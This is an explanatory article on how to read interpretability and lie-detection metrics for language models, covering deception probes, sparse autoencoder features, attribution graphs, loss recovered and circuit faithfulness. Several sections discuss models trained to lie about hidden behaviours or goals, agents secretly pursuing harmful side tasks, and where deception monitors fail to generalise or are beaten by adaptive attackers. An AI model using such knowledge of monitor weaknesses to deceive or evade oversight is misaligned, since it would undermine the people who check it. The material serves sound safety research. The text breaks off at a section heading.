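In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the headline detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using pooled token scores from all the responses instead of one average score per response. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The correction did not change the ranking of the responses, so AUROC could not have revealed the problem.

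Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested several lie detectors on two kinds of lying. In one test, they instructed models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. In the other, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One, for example, treated the user as a woman but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. The researchers checked, using the models' written reasoning, that the models held the beliefs they denied.

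Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on the base rate, and random guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so the new probe did better there because its threshold carried over better. Cooney and colleagues caution that some of the lies may be mislabelled, in which case even a perfect detector would score below 1.

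Natarajan and colleagues also found that probe performance varied widely between kinds of deception. Across ten datasets, a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design had AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.984 on Gemma 2 9B. In one case, the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation but answered a question about the company truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect the probe responds to a model departing from its assigned role as well as to falsehood.

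An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to score higher than deceptive ones, so a high reading is evidence of honesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.28 for a probe trained on one kind of lying and tested on others. Probes in that paper had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on.

Information about deception is often present in a model's activations even when a probe fails to detect it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 for probes transferred to three new settings, compared with 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 for probes trained on those settings. A low reading from a transferred probe is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest.

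Thresholds can shift even more than rankings. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical questions in other styles, AUROC fell by about 0.10 from an average of 0.775, but one model's best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A reading of 0.9 would be above the best threshold for one style and below it for another. Moving to a different set of exam questions lowered AUROC by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the set.

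Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found the same problem in a probe that checks whether texts comply with regulations. The probe still ranked texts fairly well in unfamiliar domains, but when a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations was kept fixed across domains, the false-alarm rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Setting a new threshold does not always help. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) took probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 and tested them on pairs of closely matched texts, where their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Even with thresholds chosen on such pairs, the error rate was between 23% and 33%.

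More varied training data and larger probes can improve transfer considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their strongest probes, which read many tokens and several layers at once, reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two tests of AI agents secretly carrying out a harmful side task. These scores were slightly higher than those of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions.

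They also compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, one probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold chosen using the same kind of data it was trained on, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials. This is strong evidence that probes can detect lies a model was trained to tell. But if only 1 denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the denials this probe flagged would be lies.

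### Latitude, longitude and year

Some probes give readings in physical units. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Other probes predicted the year a historical figure died, the release date of a song, film or book, or the date of a news headline.

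For the largest model, the world probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen in training. The probe for historical figures' death dates accounted for 84% of the variation, and a probe for locations within New York City accounted for only 36%.

The degrees and years come from the researchers' labels. If they had labelled places in miles from London, the same activations would have produced readings in miles. An error of 500 kilometres therefore reflects both the model and the probe. It doesn't show that the model is uncertain by 500 kilometres, or that it would be that far off if asked where the place was.

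The same 500-kilometre error also matters far more for a city on the East Coast of the United States than for one in Siberia, as Gurnee and Tegmark note. They therefore also report, for each place, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. This share averaged 7% for the largest model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

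A small error doesn't prove that a model represents geography, either. Suppose a model's activations record only which country a place is in. A probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and assign them to every place in that country. For Belgium, the errors would all be under about 200 kilometres, even though the activations contained no information about where places are within Belgium.

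Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then used it to predict the locations of places in that country. The average share of other places predicted to be closer to a place's true location than the place itself rose from 7% to 16%, which is worse but still much better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but in the wrong position. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model does represent location and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. A hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could also explain the result. Leaving out a century of historical figures at a time had less effect on predicted dates, with the corresponding share rising only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

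### Decodable and used

A probe sometimes succeeds because it has learned the answers itself, rather than because the property is easy to decode from the activations. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. If that probe also succeeds, the first probe's success on the real labels is only weak evidence about the model.

Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels of their medical answers, and the average AUROC fell to 0.488, about what guessing would give. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) did the same with a probe that chooses among nine positions in a text. The probe was then right 10.1% of the time for one model and 11.6% for another, close to the 11.1% expected by chance.

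Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe has learned the right property. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about another, such as history. Some probes transferred perfectly, but all the lies had a similar structure, so the probes may have learned that structure instead of deception. Shuffling would break the labels' link to both.

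A better check for this problem is to change only the property. Sadhu and colleagues did this with detectors meant to compare a case with a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. Deleting or replacing the rule left accuracy unchanged for their own probe and every other probe they tested. A high score for "violates the 90-day rule" from such a detector would describe the case, regardless of what the rule required.

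Even a probe that has learned the right property may read information that the model hardly uses, as the part-of-speech probes for BERT did. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it did not always go together.

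To address this, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to their probes. They found one in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model sentences such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and held the neuron's activation at different values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for the song, the film and the book they tried.

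The experiment shows that this neuron can affect the dates a model gives. It doesn't show that the probe's scale is right. Raising the probe's reading by ten years might not make the model's answer ten years later. The neuron also may not be only about dates. When the researchers set it to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most, the next token was part of a year in only two. In most of the others, it was part of a song or album title.

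### Monitors that only need to predict

A monitor can predict a model's behaviour without finding its cause, just as a barometer is useful even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use probes in this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost very little to run because they reuse activations the model already computes. In one comparison, the best probes made fewer errors than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of requests with intermediate scores to a language model reduced errors further, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini.

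A probe can be a sound monitor even if its 0.9 isn't a probability, as long as the threshold works. An operator needs to know how many attacks the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises on real traffic. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, score an agent's actions by the difference between the probe's readings after the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about misconduct, and that difference isn't a probability.

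But a monitor's predictions have to be accurate in the cases where it will be used, and a pattern with no causal role in the behaviour may disappear when conditions change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes. Their methods also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Predicting well on familiar cases is also not enough to support a claim about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish using lie detectors as one of several auditing tools, where a moderate signal is enough, from using them to support statements such as "model M does not believe it has goal G, with probability ≥ 95%". To justify that 95%, researchers would need to know how the detector performs on highly capable models that lie strategically about their own goals. Cooney and colleagues point out that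 researchers lack real examples of such models, so they have to calibrate on models they have instructed or trained to lie.

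## What does the strength of a learned feature measure?

Suppose a safety report states that a model's "deception" feature was at 0.8 while the model wrote an answer. This number is usually the feature's activation divided by the highest activation researchers have recorded for that feature, so it depends on which texts they searched. Unlike a probe's output, it usually isn't meant to estimate a probability. The word "deception" is somebody's description of what the texts with the highest activations had in common.

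### How a sparse autoencoder produces an activation

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active at a given token.

They first multiplied all the model's activations by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length of an activation equalled its number of entries. For a rescaled activation x, the autoencoder computes a value for each feature i:

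f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights that detects the feature and b_i is a constant. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions d_i and another constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training minimises the average of this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and the researchers choose its weight λ. Templeton and colleagues report a feature's activation as f_i ‖d_i‖, the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. If f_i is 4 and d_i has length 2, the activation is 8.

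A raw activation does measure something, but the penalty distorts it. In the simplest case, one feature with a direction of length 1 has to rebuild an activation of length p that points the same way. The training loss is lowest when the feature activation is p − λ/2, not p. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, which would subtract 2.5. Activations of length 10 and 3 would then produce feature activations of 7.5 and 0.5, so a ratio of about 3 to 1 would become 15 to 1.

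Later designs avoid this shrinkage, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. One keeps the k highest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature's value can then drop from 6 to 0 because other features became stronger, even if its own pattern is as strong as before.

### Why "80% of maximum" depends on the texts

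Suppose researchers record a feature's activation on four texts, then find a fifth on which it is twice the previous maximum.

| Text | Activation | Share of maximum, texts A–D | Share of maximum, texts A–E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| C | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| E | 20 | – | 100% |

Discovering text E halves the percentages for all the other texts, although neither the model nor its response to those texts has changed. Text B would have triggered a safety report's 70% alarm before text E was discovered, but not afterward.

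Samples are often small enough for this to matter. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many autoencoders, built one such page from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. Even a huge sample may miss the true maximum. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, whose activations people scale in the same way. They found that AI agents given descriptions of what activates each neuron could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

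Percentiles are more stable. If a feature was active on 10,000 tokens, one new extreme value changes the other values' percentiles by at most 0.01 percentage points. But percentiles discard the distances between values, and they depend on whether the analyst counts the tokens where the feature was off. For a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, even the weakest activation is at about the 99.9th percentile of all tokens.

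Two features at the same percentage of their maximums can also add different amounts to the reconstruction. If one feature has a maximum of 40 and another has a maximum of 2, at 50% the first adds a vector of length 20 and the second adds one of length 1. Comparing raw activations fixes this problem, but equal activations can still have unequal effects, because later layers may respond strongly to one feature's direction and hardly at all to the other's.

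### What the label adds

Someone who reads "deception feature at 0.8" as "80% deceptive" mistakes a fraction of the feature's maximum for an amount of deception, and a description of texts for a claim about the model's conduct. A feature that responds to texts about deception might be just as active when the model summarises a novel about a con artist or warns a user about a scam. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can know about lies without telling them.

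Labels also tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues closely studied a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active, and the texts with strong activations all fitted well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper, points out that by the same ratings the median text was irrelevant to the bridge. A text that activates the feature at 20% of its maximum is therefore not "20% Golden Gate Bridge", and may have nothing to do with the bridge.

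A label may mean little even if it predicts when the feature will be active on new texts. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which random structure also scored high on tests of such predictions.

### Steering at ten times the maximum

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour by changing the feature's activation, a method called steering. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then released a public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, which kept bringing up the bridge whatever the user asked.

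The demonstration was good evidence that the feature's direction can influence behaviour in a way that matches its label. It was weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because no text in the sample had activated the feature anywhere near that strongly.

Readers also can't tell from "ten times the maximum" how strongly the researchers intervened. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries, so a typical one has a length of about 64 after the rescaling described above. For a feature with a maximum of 40, ten times the maximum is 400, about six times the length of a typical activation. For a feature with a maximum of 2, ten times the maximum is 20, less than a third of that length.

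*Neuron Persona Library* (2026) gives steering strengths as multiples of the typical length of an activation. Its creators pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4% of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI.

The researchers started each test at a strength of 1.25 and, if the reply was incoherent, tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. The 884,736 tests took 1,891,603 replies, so at least 38% of the first attempts must have been incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies also changed when the only difference was which other requests the computer processed at the same time. The clearest results were more stable. When the researchers reran 580 clear personas, 536 reappeared.

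A stronger push doesn't simply produce more of the same effect, partly because transformers rescale activations to a standard length before most steps, so adding a long vector shrinks the original activation's contribution. If the push is at right angles to the original activation, the cosine similarity between the result and the original (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 1/√(1 + α²), where α is the strength. This is 0.89 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.62 at 1.25. For the push of length 400, it is 0.16, so little of the original activation would remain.

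The response also depends on which feature researchers steer and where. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues reversed the sign of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. When they reversed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they reversed the features for a final digit of 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had likewise added 6 to 6.

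### "30% of the influence" in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to show how features affect one another as a model answers a particular prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the parts that contain its neurons. In the graph, arrows run from the words of the prompt through the transcoder's features to the model's possible next tokens.

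The contribution of a source s to a target t is the activation of s times the weight of the connection:

A_st = a_s · w_st

A feature's activation is the sum of its incoming contributions if that sum exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

The transcoder imitates the MLP blocks imperfectly, so the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version for that prompt. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a reader can see that one affected the answer but not what it represents or what produced it.

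To calculate shares of influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every contribution, or set the negative ones to zero, then divide each result by the total arriving at its target. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. This invented graph shows the result for one possible next token, using absolute values in one column and only positive contributions in the other.

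| Arrow | Contribution | Share, absolute values | Share, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 → output | +6 | 60% | 86% |
| Feature 2 → output | −3 | 30% | 0% |
| Error node → output | +1 | 10% | 14% |
| Word X → feature 1 | +2 | 50% | 50% |
| Word Y → feature 1 | +2 | 50% | 50% |

The path from word X through feature 1 carries 50% of 60%, or 30%, of the influence when shares are calculated from absolute values, and 43% when only positive contributions are counted. Feature 2 also has a 30% share when absolute values are used, although it works against the output.

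Neither figure predicts what would happen without word X. Removing the word's contribution would halve feature 1's activation from 4 to 2, and the feature's contribution to the output from 6 to 3. The output's score would fall from 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, a drop of 75%. If feature 1 had an activation threshold of 3, it would switch off and the score would fall to −2.

The shares of successive nodes also overlap. Feature 1's 60% includes the 30% that passes through it from word X, so adding the two would count that 30% twice.

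Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed when they build real graphs, so the graphs also leave out any influence a word has by changing where the model attends. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected attention. A word's small share in the graph is therefore weak evidence that removing the word would change little.

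Error nodes can also account for much of the total influence. In one representative graph, 39% of the influence started from error nodes and 61% from the words of the prompt. Some of the researchers' comparisons divide only by the influence that starts from words. A path with 30% of all the influence in this graph would then have 49%, so readers need to know which total a percentage refers to.

These shares are still useful for deciding what to test. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time, the features' influence on other features, as calculated from the graphs, ranked in roughly the same order as the measured effects (a rank correlation of 0.72). The graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but the errors grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes could become badly wrong.

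### Shares depend on the dictionary

Researchers choose the size and design of an autoencoder's or transcoder's dictionary, the set of features it learns, and both can change the shares. For the prompt behind the 61% figure, Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer. In that graph, only 37% of the influence started from the words. On another prompt, the separate transcoders produced a path of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged those steps into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

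Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size using eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no match in an autoencoder half its size. In an earlier post on the research, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask put the share of new features in larger autoencoders at about 35%, which may be the source of the common summary that "a third" are missing.

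One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.35 and responded to words like "suggest" and "note". Bussmann and Leask tested whether such features held new information by adding them to the smaller autoencoder one at a time. Of the 657 unmatched features, 628 improved its reconstructions, but so did 281 of the 879 matched ones. The 0.7 similarity threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, therefore doesn't cleanly separate new features from old ones.

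A larger dictionary can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations. Suppose an analyst divides the credit for a blue square equally among the active features. With the small dictionary, "blue" and "square" get 50% each. With the larger one, which has no "blue" feature, "blue square" gets 100%.

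They found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. If a report says that "deception" accounts for 5% of the active features' total strength, that percentage could similarly change if the dictionary contained separate features for fraud, bluffing and white lies. Two autoencoders of the same size agreed much better, matching on 94% of features. But the study covered only two fairly small language models, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

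### Neurons as the unit

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids choosing a dictionary. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this problem was much smaller than people thought. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

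Anthropic published similar evidence the following month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron added the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its automatically generated label, which described only when it was active, didn't include "John".

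In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues also found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found in 2025 that transcoder features beat neurons on all their measures. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

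Using neurons instead of learned features would remove the dependence on a dictionary. But in many current models the scale of a neuron's activations is just as arbitrary, because larger output weights can make up for smaller activations. A neuron's maximum activation would still depend on the texts used to measure it, and its label would still need testing.

Percentages of neurons can mislead too. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons at each token as the smallest. But because it has so many more neurons in total, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,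 which makes the largest look simpler.

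## What does "98% recovered" say about how well a model is understood?

Some percentages are scores for a whole explanation rather than for one input or feature. Researchers may report that an autoencoder "recovers 98% of the model's performance", or that a small group of components "achieves 87%" of it on some task. Each score only places the explanation between two reference points, so 98% recovered doesn't mean that researchers understand 98% of the model. The upper point is the original model or a perfect copy of its activations. Researchers choose the lower one, which is usually a deliberately damaged model or a crude guess.

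### Loss recovered

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token in the text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, let the rest of the model run and measure the loss again. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the result with the loss after setting the same activations to zero:

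loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The score then depends on the loss of the reference model:

| Lower reference | Its loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 12.0 | 9.8 / 10.0 | 98% |
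| A milder ablation | 4.0 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 90% |
| A cruder autoencoder | 2.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 60% |

The reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount in every row. The 98% looks impressive only because the reference model is so bad. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the reference model's loss of 12.0 is worse than random guessing.

Researchers still use different references for scores with the same name. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set activations to zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses average activations, on the grounds that zeros push the network into abnormal states and exaggerate the effect of the ablation. So a 95% measured against zeros is not comparable with a 95% measured against averages.

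The average also doesn't show which tokens are affected. The loss could rise by 0.2 on every token, or by 10 on 2% of tokens and not at all on the others. Both give 98% in the first row of the table, but in the second case the reconstruction fails completely on some kinds of text. If those include the rare texts that a safety report is about, the 98% is no reason to trust the reconstruction on them.

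### One GPT-4 autoencoder at 98.2% and 10%

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores for the same autoencoder that give opposite impressions. The autoencoder, trained at OpenAI on activations from GPT-4, has 16 million features. In one score, measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gives the 98% figure in a footnote. The autoencoder's output replaced the residual stream, the vector that each layer revises and passes on. Setting that vector to zero causes such a high loss that even a very poor explanation can score well. The main text instead estimates the compute needed to train a language model whose loss matches that of GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

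Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the example above, suppose that lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times as much compute. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 then recovers 98% of the loss and matches a model trained with 10% of the compute.

The compute equivalent is the more informative of the two, since it compares the damaged GPT-4 with a working model instead of a broken one. But it can lead readers to underestimate the reconstruction. A model trained with a tenth of the compute may do nearly as well as GPT-4 on many tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that the reconstruction preserves only a tenth of GPT-4's abilities. Two models with the same average loss can also fail on different things. And calculating the equivalent requires the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outsiders seldom have.

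Both figures measure how much of the model's behaviour remains after the substitution, not how well anyone understands the model. An exact copy of the activations would score 100% on both scales without explaining anything. People still have to work out what the 16 million features mean.

### Variance explained

Variance explained measures how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x, without running the rest of the model:

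variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

The lower reference here comes from always guessing the average activation. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right, so a lower number is better in their paper.

The score also depends on the reference point. Suppose the average activation has length 10, and the average squared distance from it is 1. Guessing the average every time explains 0% of the variance, because variance is measured from the average. If distances were measured from zero instead, the denominator would be 10² + 1 = 101, and the same guess would score 99%.

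Even a score of 100% doesn't mean that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for data that vary along a single direction v. Two features of length 1 that lie 60 degrees from v on opposite sides add up to exactly v, so an autoencoder that always activates both equally can rebuild the data perfectly, although neither feature points along v. Other angles work too. The paper shows that two autoencoders can both have zero error while every feature in one is almost at right angles to every feature in the other.

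In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often autoencoders find the right features. So that they would know the right answer, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

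All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. One, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each activation, found 43% of the true features, while the other three found only 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent ones. This matters for safety work, where a concept such as sabotage may be rare. The 7–9% is not an estimate for real language models, though, because the artificial features switched on independently.

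### Scores from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis involved so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. In its own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe trained on its activations could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but random layers can still pass on information about which words they received, and a probe can learn from that. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized version of the network and checking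 how far the real result exceeds the randomized one.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary Pythia language models with ones trained on versions of those models with random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the two kinds of autoencoder explained similar amounts of variance and scored similarly on a test of how well descriptions of their features predict where those features are active.

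The test could still detect a complete lack of structure. When the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise, scores fell to near chance. Ordinary text has enough structure of its own to produce features that are easy to describe, and random layers seem to preserve that structure.

Heap and colleagues found that features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The standard scores missed this difference, though the description scores separated trained from random networks more clearly for smaller models. The researchers do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

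Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison. A random model predicts text very badly whether it uses its own activations, reconstructions or zeros, so the numerator and denominator are both close to zero.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized the autoencoder and left the language model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. One fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, and a version with its feature directions frozen at random values explained 58%. If we use the random version as the zero point, the trained autoencoder's score drops from 85% to 64%, because it explains 27 of the 42 percentage points that the random version leaves unexplained.

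A third version, which could adjust its random directions within limits, reached 79%. This result is less damning than it sounds, because an autoencoder can learn a great deal within those limits. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so training could still give it a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 times the feature's length.

### Circuit faithfulness

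A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. Its faithfulness score compares the circuit's performance with the whole model's.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and tested it by replacing the output of the other heads with averages from similar sentences with three unrelated names.

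With the full model, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. With only the circuit intact, the difference was 0.46 smaller, or 3.10:

faithfulness = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

The correct name went from about 35 times as likely as the wrong one to about 22 times as likely. The lower reference is a logit difference of zero, at which the two names are equally likely.

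The 26 heads achieved this with help from the model's MLP blocks, all of which the researchers left running. When they switched off every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The averages also preserved what the similar sentences had in common, including that a name should come next. The 87% therefore describes how well these heads help the model choose between two names, not how well they account for the whole completion.

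A faithful circuit can also be unnecessary, because the model may have a backup route to the same answer. Arora and colleagues therefore report a second score, the performance that remains after they ablate the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on this second score, while one of two duplicate routes would score 1 on both.

Wang and colleagues checked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. For most choices of heads, the two still performed similarly. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

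### Scores above 100% and below zero

Faithfulness can exceed 100% when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that push towards the wrong name. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 5 to the logit difference and the opposing ones contribute −1.44, for the model's total of 3.56. A circuit with only the helpful heads would score 5 / 3.56 = 140%. A circuit that gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one has a negative score.

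Real scores can be much further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. It describes the first as a logit difference "over 300% higher" than the full model's, but 348% of a quantity is only 248% higher than that quantity. The scores slowly approached 1 as the researchers added more features, so the 3.48 was a sign that the circuit was missing parts, not that it explained the model unusually well.

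A minimum score can let through circuits that overshoot the model's behaviour. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and flattery in language models, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between normal and altered runs. A circuit at 140% would pass, although it is further from the model's behaviour than one at 85%. The paper does report scores above 100% unchanged, so readers can notice the problem.

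*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) measures faithfulness as a distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, so a perfect score is 0, not 100%.

### Changing the ablation

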